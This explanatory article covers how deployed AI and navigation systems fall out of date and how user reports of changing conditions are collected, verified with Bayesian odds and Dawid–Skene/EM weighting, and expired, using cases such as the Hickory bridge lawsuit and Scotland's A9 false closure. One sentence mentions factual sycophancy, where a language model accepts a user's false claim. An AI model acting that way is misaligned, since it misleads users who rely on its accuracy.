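# Correcting deployed AI systems with user reports of changing conditions

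## What does a deployed AI system miss?

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, a large set of numbers that training has adjusted to fit a body of examples. A deployed model is one that people rely on for real work, such as picking routes, answering questions, steering a car, or estimating which hospital patients are about to get worse. After deployment, the weights usually stay fixed until someone retrains the model, while the world the examples came from keeps changing.

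The people who use a deployed system are often the first to notice that conditions have changed. A driver finds a barrier across the road that the app has just recommended. A nurse notices that the ward is getting a kind of patient who was rare there last year. Correcting the system with user reports means collecting what these people know, checking it, adding it to the system, and removing it once it stops being true.

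The model is only one part of the system. A navigation app also has a map, location data and a procedure for choosing routes, and an error that seems to come from the model may come from an outdated entry in one of these. The provider builds the model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital that buys a risk model from a software firm. The deployer's staff may know what is wrong but have no way to change the model's weights.

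### Three ways to fall behind

A model's training data contain nothing after a certain date, the training cutoff. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, gives the example of asking a model trained before 2023 which team Lionel Messi plays for. The model may favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami. It gives the outdated answer as fluently as when that answer was right, which is how some chatbots come to deny recent events. Training and testing take time, so the release date is a poor guide to the cutoff, and a model can already be out of date when it is released.

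A live data feed can give an AI system information from after its cutoff, but only for the places and quantities the feed covers. *Using Apps to Notify the Public of Local Road and Bridge Closures* (Deeter and Roelofs, 2024) examined this problem for Minnesota's transport department. State staff enter closures on highways and interstates into a system that navigation companies can draw on, but reporting by cities and counties was "inconsistent at best, if it even occurs". A traveller who sees no closures marked in a county may conclude that there are none. The gaps also affect populous areas. Oregon has an entry system for local closures, but its most populous county does not use it because staff already log closures in their own mapping software and do not want to enter everything twice.

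Some systems have no way to record certain conditions. Waze, a Google-owned navigation app built around drivers' reports, supports closures of a whole roadway but not of single lanes, so a closed lane shows up only through the traffic jam it causes.

Failures are hardest to spot when data arrive on time and from the right place but mean something other than what the system's designers assumed. This can happen when a system relies on a proxy, a measurement that stands in for the thing of interest. Navigation companies do not have a sensor on every street to register whether it is open, but they can use location data from phones. Google lists anonymous phone location data as a source for traffic conditions and routes in Maps, along with data from partners such as governments. Moving phones suggest an open road, but they can mislead. *Przestałem ufać Mapom Google'a. Trzy grzechy nawigacji, przez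 które tracę nerwy*, a journalist's complaint on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, describes a few construction vehicles driving along a formally closed road. The app may immediately treat the road as open, because the data contain moving points and no barriers or police tape. The article documents no particular incident of this kind and gives no source for the mechanism, so it is best taken as an illustration.

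Waze's *Mastering the "Turn Off Traffic Detection" in the WME* (the Waze Map Editor, used to change the map) explains that the app suspends a closure when a significant number of vehicles enter the closed stretch within a short time, and restores it when very few do. In the guide's example, a closure is planned for 7 to 10 in the evening. Cars are still coming through at 7:00, so the closure doesn't start. By 7:15 the road is quiet and the closure takes effect. Waze suspends it when traffic appears at 8:30, restores it after five minutes without traffic, and ends it at 10:00 as planned.

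According to the guide, Waze suspends a closure only when "relatively a lot" of traffic crosses it, so two or three dump trucks probably would not reopen a street. Traffic at a busy construction site might, as might residents' cars on a street they can still enter. Editors can switch off the detection of crossing traffic, and the guide lists resident access and construction among the reasons to do so. Another reason is an open express lane beside a closed carriageway, where Waze can mistake phones in one for phones in the other.

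Conversely, Waze can treat missing traffic as a sign that a road is closed. It detects some closures automatically, and if an editor deletes one of these and no traffic appears within a few minutes, the system creates it again. On a road that hardly anyone uses at that hour, the data would look much the same whether the road was open or closed, so the system would restore the closure even if the editor knew the road was open.

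Not every false road closure comes from a proxy. Clubic's *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* reports that in September 2026 Google Maps showed Scotland's A9 as closed when it was open and sent camper vans and a coach down a single-track road. Google attributed the mistake to a technical problem and gave no details. A driver on the A9 could report that the road was open without knowing the cause, and the report would be equally useful whatever the cause was.

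### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it now meets. A distribution, here, is the pattern of how often each kind of input, x, occurs together with its right answer, y. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* writes the shift as p_train ≠ p_test, where p_train describes the training data and p_test the data the model faces afterwards. The shift can occur in either of two places, both of which matter a good deal for user reports.

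In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the right answer for any given input, p(y|x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that was trained on daytime images and now works at night. It should still label pedestrians as pedestrians, but the brightness and contrast of the images are unlike anything in training. Heavier rain or fog than the designers allowed for can have the same effect. So can a fault in the system, such as a blurred camera or a software module that treats temperatures as Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit.

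In concept shift p(y|x) changes: the same input now has a different right answer. The question about Messi fits this definition neatly. Its wording is the same before and after his transfer, and only the correct reply has moved. (The survey also defines label shift, in which the mix of answers changes but each answer goes with the same inputs as before. More patients have flu in January, say, with the same symptoms as ever.)

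Covariate shift tends to be detectable from the input. Night images, for example, are measurably darker, and out-of-distribution detection methods flag inputs unlike the training data. These methods can't detect a pure concept shift, because the inputs look the same and only the correct answers have changed. Information about such a shift has to come from outside the model, and users who have seen the change are one of the few sources.

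### Reports, ratings and instructions

A report is a user's statement about the world, such as "the bridge is out". Its truth doesn't depend on what the system did, other people can check it, and if it is true, it matters to every driver heading that way.

A rating is a user's judgment of the system's output, such as "bad answer" or a thumbs-down. It shows that the user was dissatisfied, but very little about why. A thumbs-down on a route could mean that a bridge is missing or only that the route has a toll. Many of them in one place may show the operator where to look, but they don't include the information needed to correct the route.

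An instruction such as "avoid this area" states what the user wants done. It is neither true nor false, and the user doesn't need to give evidence for it. The user may be avoiding a closed bridge or may just dislike the neighbourhood. The system can comply without knowing which, as long as it doesn't divert everyone else too.

Real interfaces mix these kinds of feedback. SE-ML's *Collect and Incentivize User Feedback from Deployed Models*, an entry in an online catalogue of engineering practices, lists binary ratings alongside free-text comments and forms in which users submit a better output. *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop* (Andersen and Maalej, 2023) describes a pattern called "Thumbs Up or Down" that lets people overwrite or relabel the model's result, which provides far more information than a binary rating. Such a correction often includes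 a report. A user who replaces "Paris Saint-Germain" with "Inter Miami" is saying something about the world, although the correction alone does not show whether the first answer was out of date or had always been wrong. SE-ML recommends storing each piece of feedback with the original input and output and a timestamp. The timestamp is especially important when conditions change, because a correction made in March may itself be wrong by June.

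According to Waze's *Report road closures*, a driver's closure report changes that driver's own route immediately, but the closure appears on the map only once more drivers report it. In effect, the app treats the report as an instruction for the sender's route and as unproven for everyone else. This seems sensible, because a mistaken report sends only the driver who made it on a detour.

### The correction loop

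A report is one part of a correction loop. Someone notices a change in conditions and reports it, a person or program checks the report, the system is updated, and a person or rule later confirms or withdraws the update.

User reports can reveal a change only if someone encounters it and recognises that it is more than a quirk of the day. Nobody reports changes on a road that nobody drives, and users don't report a wrong answer if they trust it and never find out that it was wrong.

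The person who notices a change then needs a feedback channel, the route by which a report travels from a user to whoever or whatever can change the system. A channel isn't always available. Waze users can report a closure from a phone or through a phone connected to the dashboard, but not on Android Automotive, the version of Android built into cars. Sometimes a private channel works. A campaigner quoted by Clubic said that Google fixed the A9 after a member of her group contacted the Maps team in London. Even when a channel exists, reports may not lead to a correction, which was the complaint after a driver died at a collapsed bridge in Hickory, North Carolina.

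The next step, verification, uses other reports, sensors, records and the reporter's history to estimate whether a report is true. If verification is too strict, true reports go unused. According to Wazeopedia, the Waze editors' own wiki, a closure reported in the app generally stays hidden from other drivers until several more users have reported it. On a quiet road, the next driver to see the closure may be hours away. Verification that is too lax lets one false report misdirect everyone. Language models make a similar error, called factual sycophancy, when they accept a user's false claim that they would otherwise reject.

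A system can also check a user's report against the same data that caused its mistake. Suppose construction trucks have made a closed road look open, and a driver reports the closure. If the system checks that report against traffic data, it uses the same trucks as evidence a second time.

A report that passes the check still has to reach the part of the system that makes the decision, and often several systems each keep their own copy of the facts. During bridge works in Pittsburgh, drivers kept turning onto a closed street. WPXI's *Some GPS programs guiding drivers to closed Commercial Street* (2026) reported that PennDOT, the state transport department, learned of the error over a weekend and quickly reported it. On the Tuesday a journalist entered a test route, and both Apple Maps and 511PA sent him down the closed street. Outsiders can't tell whether Apple had rejected the report or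 not yet got to it. But PennDOT runs 511PA itself, so its own service was directing drivers down a street it knew was closed.

Updating a navigation app usually means changing a record in a database. For a language model, the simplest method is in-context updating, where the model revises its answer based on something in the current conversation, but this alone doesn't help the next user. Three other methods can produce longer-lasting changes.

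Retrieval means fetching documents or records when someone asks a question and giving them to the model to read. If someone corrects a document, the answer can change without changing the model, as long as the search finds the corrected version and the model uses it.

A memory store is a database of past corrections that the system consults without changing the model's weights. An operator can inspect an entry and delete it if it turns out to be wrong.

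A weight update changes the model's parameters through further training or direct editing. Andersen and Maalej describe a routine version in which developers retrain a deployed model at regular intervals, such as daily, or whenever enough newly labelled data have built up.

When a closed road reopens, the system has to remove the correction. Under an expiry rule, an accepted report stops having effect unless someone confirms it again. Google Maps normally asks other drivers to confirm a hazard and clears it if nobody does, but in October 2026 this seemed to stop working in parts of the United States. *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away* (McNeal, 2026) describes how users around Chicago and several other Midwestern cities found crash alerts and other reports still on the map hours or days later. The cause was unknown.

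A closure notice that expires too soon sends drivers back to a road that is still shut. The local systems that Deeter and Roelofs reviewed therefore remind staff before a closure expires, so that they can extend it or let it lapse. The two consultants advise sending the reminder to several people, in case the one who entered the closure is out of the office.

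## How does a user's report reach the system?

On 30 September 2022, Philip Paxson was driving home in Hickory, North Carolina, when his Jeep went off a collapsed bridge into a creek and he drowned. A year later, his family sued Google for negligence, claiming that he was following Google Maps and that Google already knew about the collapse (Schoenbaum, 2023).

The bridge was on a private road. Neighbours had worried about it since 2013, according to the local television station WCNC (2023). State troopers found no barriers or warning signs there, according to WHYY's *Google sued for negligence after man drove off collapsed bridge* (2023).

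In September 2020, two years before the death, another Hickory resident used the "suggest an edit" feature in Google Maps to report that the app was directing drivers over the collapsed bridge. That November, Google sent her an email confirming that it had received her report and was reviewing the change. The family included these emails in their court filing and, as Schoenbaum reported, claim that Google took no further action. If they are right, Google received an accurate report but did not correct the map.

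Most of the case against Google is still unproven. In Saltz Mongeluzzi Bendesky's *Lawsuit filed against Google, Private Road Owners* (2023), the family's lawyers claim that residents repeatedly asked Google to mark the road closed, and that the map still showed the bridge as passable after Google learned of the death. Google expressed sympathy, told the Associated Press that it aimed to give accurate routes, and said it was reviewing the suit, but its reply did not address the emails.

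To win, the family would have to show that Google owed Paxson a duty of care and breached it by failing to redirect or warn him. McGraw Hill's *Family Sues Google for Father's Death* (2023), a textbook publisher's case summary, raises both questions. It also cites North Carolina's rule of contributory negligence, under which a claimant whose own carelessness helped cause the accident can lose the whole claim. The family is also suing two companies and a man whom they hold responsible for the bridge, and a court could find those defendants liable even if it cleared Google. The case is in Wake County Superior Court (no. 23CV026335-910). Press coverage records no ruling, settlement or trial, so it is still an open question whether a company that acknowledges such a report has a legal duty to act on it.

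### Two routes into the map

Google Maps users report incidents one way and errors in the map itself another way. According to Fakti's *Google Maps has started showing non-existent accidents*, drivers can report accidents, traffic jams, roadworks and other hazards. Other drivers in the area then see an icon and can confirm that the hazard is still there. Google has offered these alerts on phones since 2019. In 2024 it extended them to Android Auto and CarPlay, which put phone apps on a car's built-in screen. It also began using some of the data that Waze drivers submit, so a report made in Waze can reach Google Maps users.

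Reports of errors in the map itself go through a slower process. In *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc in Scotland*, deCourville (2026) describes how to report wrong directions. On a computer, the user asks for directions to the destination, opens the route details, selects "Send Product Feedback" and flags the incorrect step. A separate menu item lets people add or fix a road. deCourville writes that reporting a problem requires a computer. This seems too strong as a general statement, because Google says in *Regulation 28* (2024), a letter to an English coroner, that users can also send feedback from the phone app.

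The location of the reporting form matters because someone who has just found a bridge missing is in a car. If they can't report it until they get home, they have to reconstruct the route, and by then the app may recommend a different one. Many people will presumably not report the problem under those conditions.

How a user reports a change also affects how long the correction lasts. An incident alert suits a crash, which will be gone in an hour or two. But an alert about a missing bridge on a quiet private road could expire because nobody came by to confirm it, even though the bridge is still missing. For the correction to last, someone has to change the road on the map, and a driver who taps the hazard button has no particular reason to know this.

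Google can also learn about a road without a user report. When the Küchelberg tunnel opened in Merano, in northern Italy, Google Maps and other route planners did not at first recognise it. In STOL's *Küchelbergtunnel*, Philipp Sicher, the director of the province's road service, said that nobody can contact Google directly and that the company identifies new routes from drivers' data. Less than a week after the tunnel opened, it was in both Google's and Apple's maps. Location data worked here because people drove through the tunnel even though the app did not yet show it.

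### Buttons, text and speech

A button with a fixed set of categories is quick to press and gives the operator reports that a program can count. Ten presses of "road closed" at one junction are easy to combine. However, drivers can report only what the designers thought of. If no category fits, the driver has to pick the nearest one or give up.

Free text lets people describe anything, including the decisive detail ("the bridge is gone, the road just ends"). But a person or a program has to read it and work out which road the writer means. Two people may describe the same bridge so differently that nobody connects their reports.

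Spoken reports are meant to let users describe a problem as freely as they could in text, with less typing. In October 2024 Google announced spoken reporting for Waze, built on its Gemini language models, and offered it first to a group of testers. The driver taps the report button and describes the problem in ordinary words, for example by saying that cars are backing up ahead. The language model identifies the type of event, and the app can prompt the driver for more detail if the description is too vague. Waze then adds the report to the map.

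Software has to interpret a spoken report before it reaches the map. The software may get the words wrong in a noisy car, or get them right and choose the wrong category. It might also file "they've shut it up by the school" as a closure of the road the driver is on, when the driver meant the next one. A follow-up question can catch such mistakes but takes up more of the driver's attention. Google's announcement gave no figures on how often the software interprets drivers correctly, or on whether speech brings in more reports than buttons do. The report must also be filed under one of the map's existing categories, so any detail that fits none of them may be lost.

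### What the report should carry with it

A phone can attach the place and time automatically, which saves the driver some work and makes the report far easier to check. But the attached place can be wrong. A driver who waits for a safe moment to report a fallen tree may be a kilometre past it, and on a divided road the report must also specify the carriageway. If the driver sends the report from home in the evening, the time of sending is a poor guide to when they saw the obstruction.

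Software developers have the same difficulty with bug reports. *What Makes a Good Bug Report?* (Bettenburg, Just, Schröter and colleagues, 2008) surveyed developers and users of three large open-source projects, Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla. Developers most wanted the steps that reproduce a fault, the program's record of the crash, and a test case, but the people reporting bugs found these the hardest to supply. The study did not concern maps, but the remedy applies well enough to them. The system should record everything it can, so that users have to add only the rest.

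For a navigation app, this would include the recommended route, the map version, and the driver's position and direction. The feedback form that deCourville describes captures some of this, since flagging one step of a route ties the complaint to a particular instruction. That shows what went wrong much more clearly than "bad directions near Hickory" would.

The system can wait for reports or prompt users for them. If it waits, it receives reports only from people who notice the problem, know where the button is and care enough to press it. Prompting brings in answers from people who would never have volunteered one, but it interrupts them while they drive. Google Maps prompts drivers when they approach a hazard that someone has already reported, which helps to establish whether that hazard is still there but can't uncover one that nobody has reported. To find unreported hazards, an app would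 need some other reason to ask, such as several drivers leaving the recommended route at the same point. Asking the next driver who did so one question, once the car had stopped, might be very useful.

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, 2019) gives designers eighteen guidelines, which Microsoft now distributes as part of its HAX Toolkit for designing AI products. They include making it easy to correct the system when it is wrong, encouraging detailed feedback during ordinary use, and showing people how their actions will affect the system's later behavior. The *People + AI Guidebook*, from Google's People + AI Research group, separates explicit feedback, which people give deliberately, from implicit feedback, which the system gathers from what they do. The phones in the Merano tunnel supplied implicit feedback. The guidebook also advises designers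 to tell users what their feedback will change and when.

This advice is sensible, but there is little evidence that following it brings in more or better reports. Amershi and colleagues had 49 design practitioners try the guidelines on 20 existing products. The study tested whether the guidelines were clear and relevant but did not compare the reports that different designs collected. Much of the advice is also meant for feedback about preferences. Someone who asks for fewer sad songs can hear at once whether the request worked, but someone who reports a missing bridge may never drive that way again to see whether anyone changed the map.

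### After the report is sent

Google acknowledged the Hickory report by email in November 2020, about two months after the resident sent it. An acknowledgement like this confirms that the report arrived, but it doesn't show whether a person has read it or let the sender tell a slow review from an abandoned one. It could also do some harm if a resident who learns that Google is reviewing the problem reasonably sees no need to report it again or warn anyone else.

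The best evidence that people who report problems care about the outcome comes from outside AI. *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation* (Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto, 2017) studied FixMyStreet, a British website on which people report potholes, broken street lights and similar problems to the responsible authority. It found that people whose first report led to a repair were 57 per cent more likely to make a second. The study was observational, so some of the difference may come from where people live or from the kind of people who report easily fixed problems. It also measured the effect of repairs, and merely telling people the outcome may have a smaller effect. Still, the study suggests that a company that ignores reports will receive fewer of them, and it may then take the lack of reports as a sign that nothing needs correcting.

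An operator that tells people the outcome of their reports has to get it right. National Highways' *Google maps and apple maps showing wrong info* (2022) is an anonymous FixMyStreet report to the agency that runs England's major roads. A northbound slip road had been closed for months, but satnavs still directed drivers to it, and heavy vehicles were making dangerous U-turns. The website forwarded the report in under a minute. Eighteen days later, someone posted an anonymous update telling the reporter to contact Google and changed the status to "Fixed". The update doesn't indicate that anyone had corrected a map, but the report would count as a success if the channel were judged by its share of fixed reports.

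Reports also differ in how much harm a delay can do. A wrong speed limit or a misspelled street name can wait. A missing bridge shouldn't wait in the same queue, and the operator can sort for this without first deciding whether the report is true. Suppose the report has probability p of being true. Let H be the expected harm from continuing to send drivers that way if it is true, and D the cost of needless detours if it is false. Taking the road out of the recommended routes during the review makes sense when

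pH > (1 − p)D

Suppose, for illustration, that H is 10,000 times D. Then the precaution is worth taking even if the report has only about a one in 10,000 chance of being true. For a little-used private road where drivers have another way home, a single report would be enough.

People could abuse such a rule, or honest mistakes could close many roads on the map. This is a serious worry on busy roads, where D can be very large.

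### The false closure of the A9

The false closure of Scotland's A9 between Dunkeld and Pitlochry, which began on a Friday in September 2026, was the opposite error. The app sent drivers onto the U163, a minor road with no passing places that runs from Ballinluig through Tulliemet to Guay. Clubic, citing the BBC, reports that traffic was going both ways and that everyone had to reverse whenever two vehicles met without room to pass. Some drivers had to pull off into fields, according to 24ur's *Navigacija jih je zavedla*, a Slovenian account that also draws on the BBC.

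Several vehicles reached about 65 km/h on this road. Joanne Boyne, of Guay, told the BBC that her parents in Tulliemet had not left home since the Friday, even for a walk, because the traffic was too dangerous. Her drive of about five kilometres to see them took 45 minutes instead of the usual ten. Residents worried that an ambulance or fire engine could not get through. At about 7.50 on the Monday morning, Boyne still found three cars waiting on the A9 to turn onto the U163.

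It is not obvious who should have reported the error. The drivers who obeyed the app left the A9 before they could see that it was open. Laura Hansler, who campaigns for a wider A9 with A9 Dual Action, said that drivers on this road take every diversion as a sign of a real incident. The villagers could see the traffic but not its cause. Drivers who ignored the diversion and stayed on the A9 could see that it was open, but they had little reason to report a journey that had gone well.

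The day after the diversions began, Transport Scotland, the national transport agency, posted on X that the A9 was open and warned drivers about the unsuitable route that Google Maps was giving them. The post could help people who read it before they set off, but it didn't change the map. The agency has told Hansler that it has no direct relationship with satnav companies such as Google and sends them no data.

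By her account, the only public one, Google made the correction after a member of her group contacted the Maps team in London. Google blamed a technical problem and did not say how it had learned of the false closures. deCourville and Clubic report that users were still complaining of trouble several days later, but neither establishes whether the false closures had come back.

Something similar had happened on the road before. The Courier, a Dundee newspaper, reported that Google Maps had shown the A9 as closed between Perth and Luncarty since roadworks began there in April, although the road had stayed open. Diverted traffic went through villages such as Almondbank. One resident said people had already told Google, and a local councillor described a frustrating attempt to get the map corrected.

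Road authorities elsewhere have had the same trouble, even after telling Google. In British Columbia, Google Maps showed a closure of several weeks on the Coquihalla, a major highway that was open. The agency responsible for the road posted a correction on 10 June 2022 and wrote three days later that it had told the company "to no avail", according to CTV News' *Google Maps incorrectly suggests weeks-long closure on major B.C. highway*. Such an agency usually knows whether its road is open, but its report may count for very little if it arrives by the same route as a stranger's complaint.

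Google Maps showed false road closures across Germany over a public holiday in May 2025, and people contacted the police and local authorities, according to Engadget's *Google Maps falsely told drivers in Germany*. People seem to report such errors to whoever is responsible for the road, but those bodies can't edit the map. Google told reporters that its traffic information came from public authorities, other suppliers and its own users, but it never said which had supplied the false closures.

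### A channel that requires an answer

In England and Wales, a coroner who finds a risk of future deaths can send a formal report to any organisation with the power to reduce that risk, and the organisation must respond within 56 days. In August 2024 a coroner in Milton Keynes sent Google two such reports about a collision on the A5 that killed two people. A driver who appeared to have been using a satnav had turned the wrong way up a slip road at the Little Brickhill junction, past "No Entry" signs, and hit another car.

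National Highways had already taken measures at the junction, but drivers kept making the same mistake. Police enquiries and information from members of the public suggested that spoken directions might be confusing drivers. These were effectively user reports, and they reached Google through the police and a coroner after two deaths.

Google replied 55 days after the first report. It said it was unclear whether Google Maps had been involved. Its staff had nevertheless reviewed dashcam footage from National Highways and were changing the timing and wording of the spoken directions, so that drivers approaching this kind of junction would hear "after the overpass, turn right". In the letter, Google listed user feedback among the measures that keep navigation safe. It said a change like this needs considerable internal testing before release, and gave no launch date.

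## How can a system tell a true report from a false one?

Google took 55 days to answer a coroner's report about one junction. By contrast, according to Google's *Crash history alerts arrive to the Waze map*, Waze drivers worldwide report an accident about every two seconds, which is roughly 43,000 a day. Software has to judge nearly all of these reports, usually before anyone could check the road.

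The software can only estimate the probability that a report is true, so the operator has to decide how high that probability must be before the app changes anyone's route.

### What one report is worth

Suppose that one road in 1,000 is closed at any given time. A driver who passes a closed road reports it with probability 0.05, since most people don't bother. A driver who passes an open road reports a closure with probability 0.0001, because of a slip of the finger, a misread sign or malice. (These figures are only for illustration. An operator would have to estimate its own from past reports.)

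Suppose one driver passes each of a million roads. About 1,000 of the roads are closed, and drivers correctly report 50 of them. The other 999,000 are open, and drivers falsely report about 100 of them as closed. A single report therefore has about a 33% chance of being true (50 in 150). Drivers very rarely report a closure that isn't there, but there are so many open roads that false reports still outnumber true ones.

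Bayes' theorem gives the same result for any set of figures. It states that

P(closed | report) = P(report | closed) × P(closed) / P(report)

where the bar means "given". The same formula holds for an open road, and dividing one by the other removes P(report):

P(closed | report) / P(open | report) = [P(closed) / P(open)] × [P(report | closed) / P(report | open)]

The left side is the odds, after the report, that the road is closed. The first bracket is the odds before the report, here 1 to 999. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely a passing driver is to report a closure when the road is closed as when it is open. Here that ratio is 0.05/0.0001, or 500. The odds after the report are therefore 500 to 999, which is again a probability of 33%.

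If a second driver independently reports the same closure, the odds go up by another factor of 500, to about 250 to 1, or a probability of 99.6%. "Independently" here means that once we know whether the road is open or closed, the first report doesn't change the chance of the second.

A copied report fails this test. Suppose the second user sees the first report on the map and repeats it without looking at the road. That user would have sent the same report whether the road was open or closed, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 33%.

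Even a small chance of copying makes a second report much weaker evidence. Suppose that, after the first report, one passing driver in 100 would repeat it whatever the road looked like, and the rest behave as before. The likelihood ratio of the second report then falls from 500 to about 6, because copying, at 1 in 100, is far more common than an ordinary false report, at 1 in 10,000. The probability after two reports is then 75% instead of 99.6%. Honest drivers can also make the same mistake without copying each other, for example when a badly placed sign makes a lane closure look like a road closure.

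The calculation leaves out drivers who pass and report nothing, whose silence is slight evidence that the road is open.

### How sure is sure enough?

The earlier rule for diverting drivers during a review also applies here. Let p be the probability that the road is closed, C_missed the cost of ignoring a true report and C_false the cost of accepting a false one. The app should remove the road from its recommended routes when the expected cost of keeping it is higher than that of removing it:

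p × C_missed > (1 − p) × C_false

Collecting the terms in p gives a threshold:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, which takes two independent reports to reach. If a missed closure does twenty times as much harm as a false one, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%, and one report is enough.

At the lower threshold, about two-thirds of the roads that the app closes on one report will actually be open. The threshold is set this low because avoiding one serious accident is worth many detours, but it also lets one person close a road by lying. The app receives the same tap whether the driver has seen a barrier or just wants less traffic outside the house, so it estimates a 33% chance of closure either way. With a 50% threshold, the liar would need a second account to close the road.

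If lying works, more people will probably try it. Suppose the probability of a false report rises tenfold, to 0.001. The likelihood ratio drops to 50, and a single report now gives a probability of 4.8%, almost at the threshold. If lying became any more common, the app would have to ignore single reports, including those from honest drivers.

The operator has options between closing the road for everyone and ignoring the report. Waze, as described earlier, immediately reroutes the driver who reported a closure and waits for more reports before showing it to others. An app could also display a warning without changing routes, or ask the next driver who passes whether the road is closed. Asking does much less harm than wrongly closing the road or wrongly leaving it open, so it makes sense even when a report is too doubtful to justify a closure.

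### Learning who is reliable

So far every driver has had the same likelihood ratio, although some report carefully and others press the wrong button. To give each driver a separate ratio, the operator would need to know which of their past reports were true, but for most roads nobody ever checked.

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way around this in 1979. They wanted to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers that might contain errors, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains. Their model estimates the truth and each source's reliability together. If people agree about most roads, someone who usually sides with the consensus is probably careful, so their answer should count for more on the roads where people disagree.

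Suppose five drivers pass the same six roads, and an app asks each driver whether each road is closed. The last two columns show each driver's estimated accuracy after one and two rounds of the calculation.

| Driver | Road 1 | Road 2 | Road 3 | Road 4 | Road 5 | Road 6 | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | closed | open | closed | open | closed | closed | 83% | 93% |
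| Ben | closed | open | closed | open | closed | closed | 83% | 93% |
| Cara | closed | closed | closed | open | open | open | 67% | 53% |
| Dev | open | open | closed | closed | closed | open | 67% | 55% |
| Ewa | closed | open | open | closed | closed | open | 67% | 55% |
| Majority | closed | open | closed | open | closed | open | | |

The calculation starts by treating the majority vote as the truth. Road 6 then counts as open, by three votes to two. Ana and Ben each agree with the majority on five of the six roads, so their estimated accuracy is 83%. The other three each agree on four, so theirs is 67%.

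Next, the program re-estimates whether each road is closed, giving more weight to the more accurate drivers. Ana and Ben each have an accuracy of 5/6, so they are right five times as often as wrong, and each "closed" report multiplies the odds that Road 6 is closed by 5. Cara, Dev and Ewa are each right twice as often as wrong, so each "open" report divides the odds by 2. Starting from even odds, the final odds are 25 to 8, or a 76% chance that Road 6 is closed, even though three of the five drivers reported it open.

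The program then recalculates everyone's accuracy from these new probabilities. Ana's answer for Road 6, which had counted as wrong, now counts as 0.76 of a correct answer. Her accuracy rises to 93%, while the other three fall to between 53% and 55%, hardly better than tossing a coin. Using these new accuracies, the chance that Road 6 is closed is about 99%.

Repeating the two steps until the figures settle is called the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm. Whoever runs it has to decide when to stop. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used EM to combine the answers of two language models, and stopped when a round changed the fit by less than one part in a million or after 100 rounds.

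The example gives each driver a single accuracy figure, a simplification that *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) calls the "one-coin" model. The full Dawid–Skene model gives each reporter a confusion matrix, which holds the probability of each answer for each true state of the road. The figures 0.05 and 0.0001 in the earlier example would be two entries in such a matrix. This matters for someone who calls nearly every road closed. When that person answers "closed" it means very little, but a rare "open" is worth taking seriously. If c_i(k, z_i) is the probability that reporter i gives answer z_i when the true state is k, and π_k is how common state k is overall, then

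P(state k | all answers) ∝ π_k × c_1(k, z_1) × c_2(k, z_2) × …

The symbol ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Otherwise, this is the same Bayesian update as before, with a separate likelihood ratio for each person.

Not every reporter has to answer about every road. *Online Crowdsourcing* (2015) enters a zero where a worker has given no label, and the calculation uses the answers that exist. *SURF* (2020) applies the model to people who correct a classifier while using it at work. Like drivers, these users are busy and sometimes wrong. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) shows that, under the model's assumptions, the method accurately estimates both the labels and the reporters' abilities.

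The answers in the table would fit just as well if Ana and Ben were nearly always wrong and every verdict were reversed. Only starting from the majority vote rules this out, so a bad first estimate can produce a bad answer. *Spectral Methods meet EM* therefore uses another statistical technique to get a better first estimate, and proves that under mild conditions a single round of EM then comes close to the best achievable accuracy.

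Starting with some cases whose answers are known also helps a system tell true reports from false ones. The GitHub study started its calculation from 400 items that people had labelled by hand. A map operator could start from a few hundred roads that inspectors had visited.

The model's biggest weakness is its assumption that reporters err independently once the true state is fixed. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* calls this the key assumption and says that it simplifies reality but that the model has proved very useful. In the table, Ana and Ben gave identical answers about all six roads. If they are two careful drivers, treating them as reliable is correct. But one person might be running both accounts, and could have told the truth about five roads to build up trust before lying about the sixth. The calculation would still give a 99% chance that Road 6 was closed.

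### Reputation and the newcomer

A reputation score is a simpler way to use a reporter's history. The operator counts how many of a person's past reports turned out to be right and gives more weight to new reports from people with good records.

A common way to score a user's reliability is (r + 1)/(n + 2), where r is the number of correct reports out of n. A newcomer starts at 1/2, and someone who has been right nine times out of nine scores 10/11, or 91%. The simplest score, r/n, would rate someone whose only report was correct as perfect, and it can't rate a newcomer at all.

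In the one-coin model, if a newcomer's accuracy is set at 1/2, their reports have a likelihood ratio of 1 and therefore no effect, even though the first person to reach a fallen bridge may never have reported anything before. The operator could instead start newcomers with the average record of all drivers, which is fairer to them and usually more accurate. But then anyone who can easily open new accounts can send many reports that each carry the weight of an average driver's.

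In the mid-2010s, Waze had a social form of reputation in which users rose in the rankings by contributing reports and receiving "thanks" from other drivers. Thanks measure whether people found a report useful, which isn't quite the same as whether it was true, and someone with several accounts can thank their own reports.

People can also earn a good record on easy reports. Someone could report obvious traffic jams for a month, then use the resulting trust to get one false road closure accepted. If the operator counts a report as right only when other users agree with it, the first person to notice a change is penalised, because hours may pass before anyone else confirms a correct report.

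Operators can limit the number of false reports from one account without checking each one. According to Fakti.bg, Google Maps can restrict an account that sends too many alerts, so that other users no longer see its new ones. This stops one account from filling a city's map with false crash reports, but it doesn't stop an account from sending a single, well-chosen false report.

### Checking reports against sensors and records

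A sensor reading can change the odds in the same way as another report. Suppose the probability of a closure is 33% after one driver's report, and the operator then sees no moving phones on the road for ten minutes. On a busy road, this might happen 90% of the time if the road is closed and 1% of the time if it is open. The likelihood ratio is 90, so the probability rises to about 98%. On a country lane with little traffic, the figures might be 98% and 90%, and the probability would rise only to about 35%.

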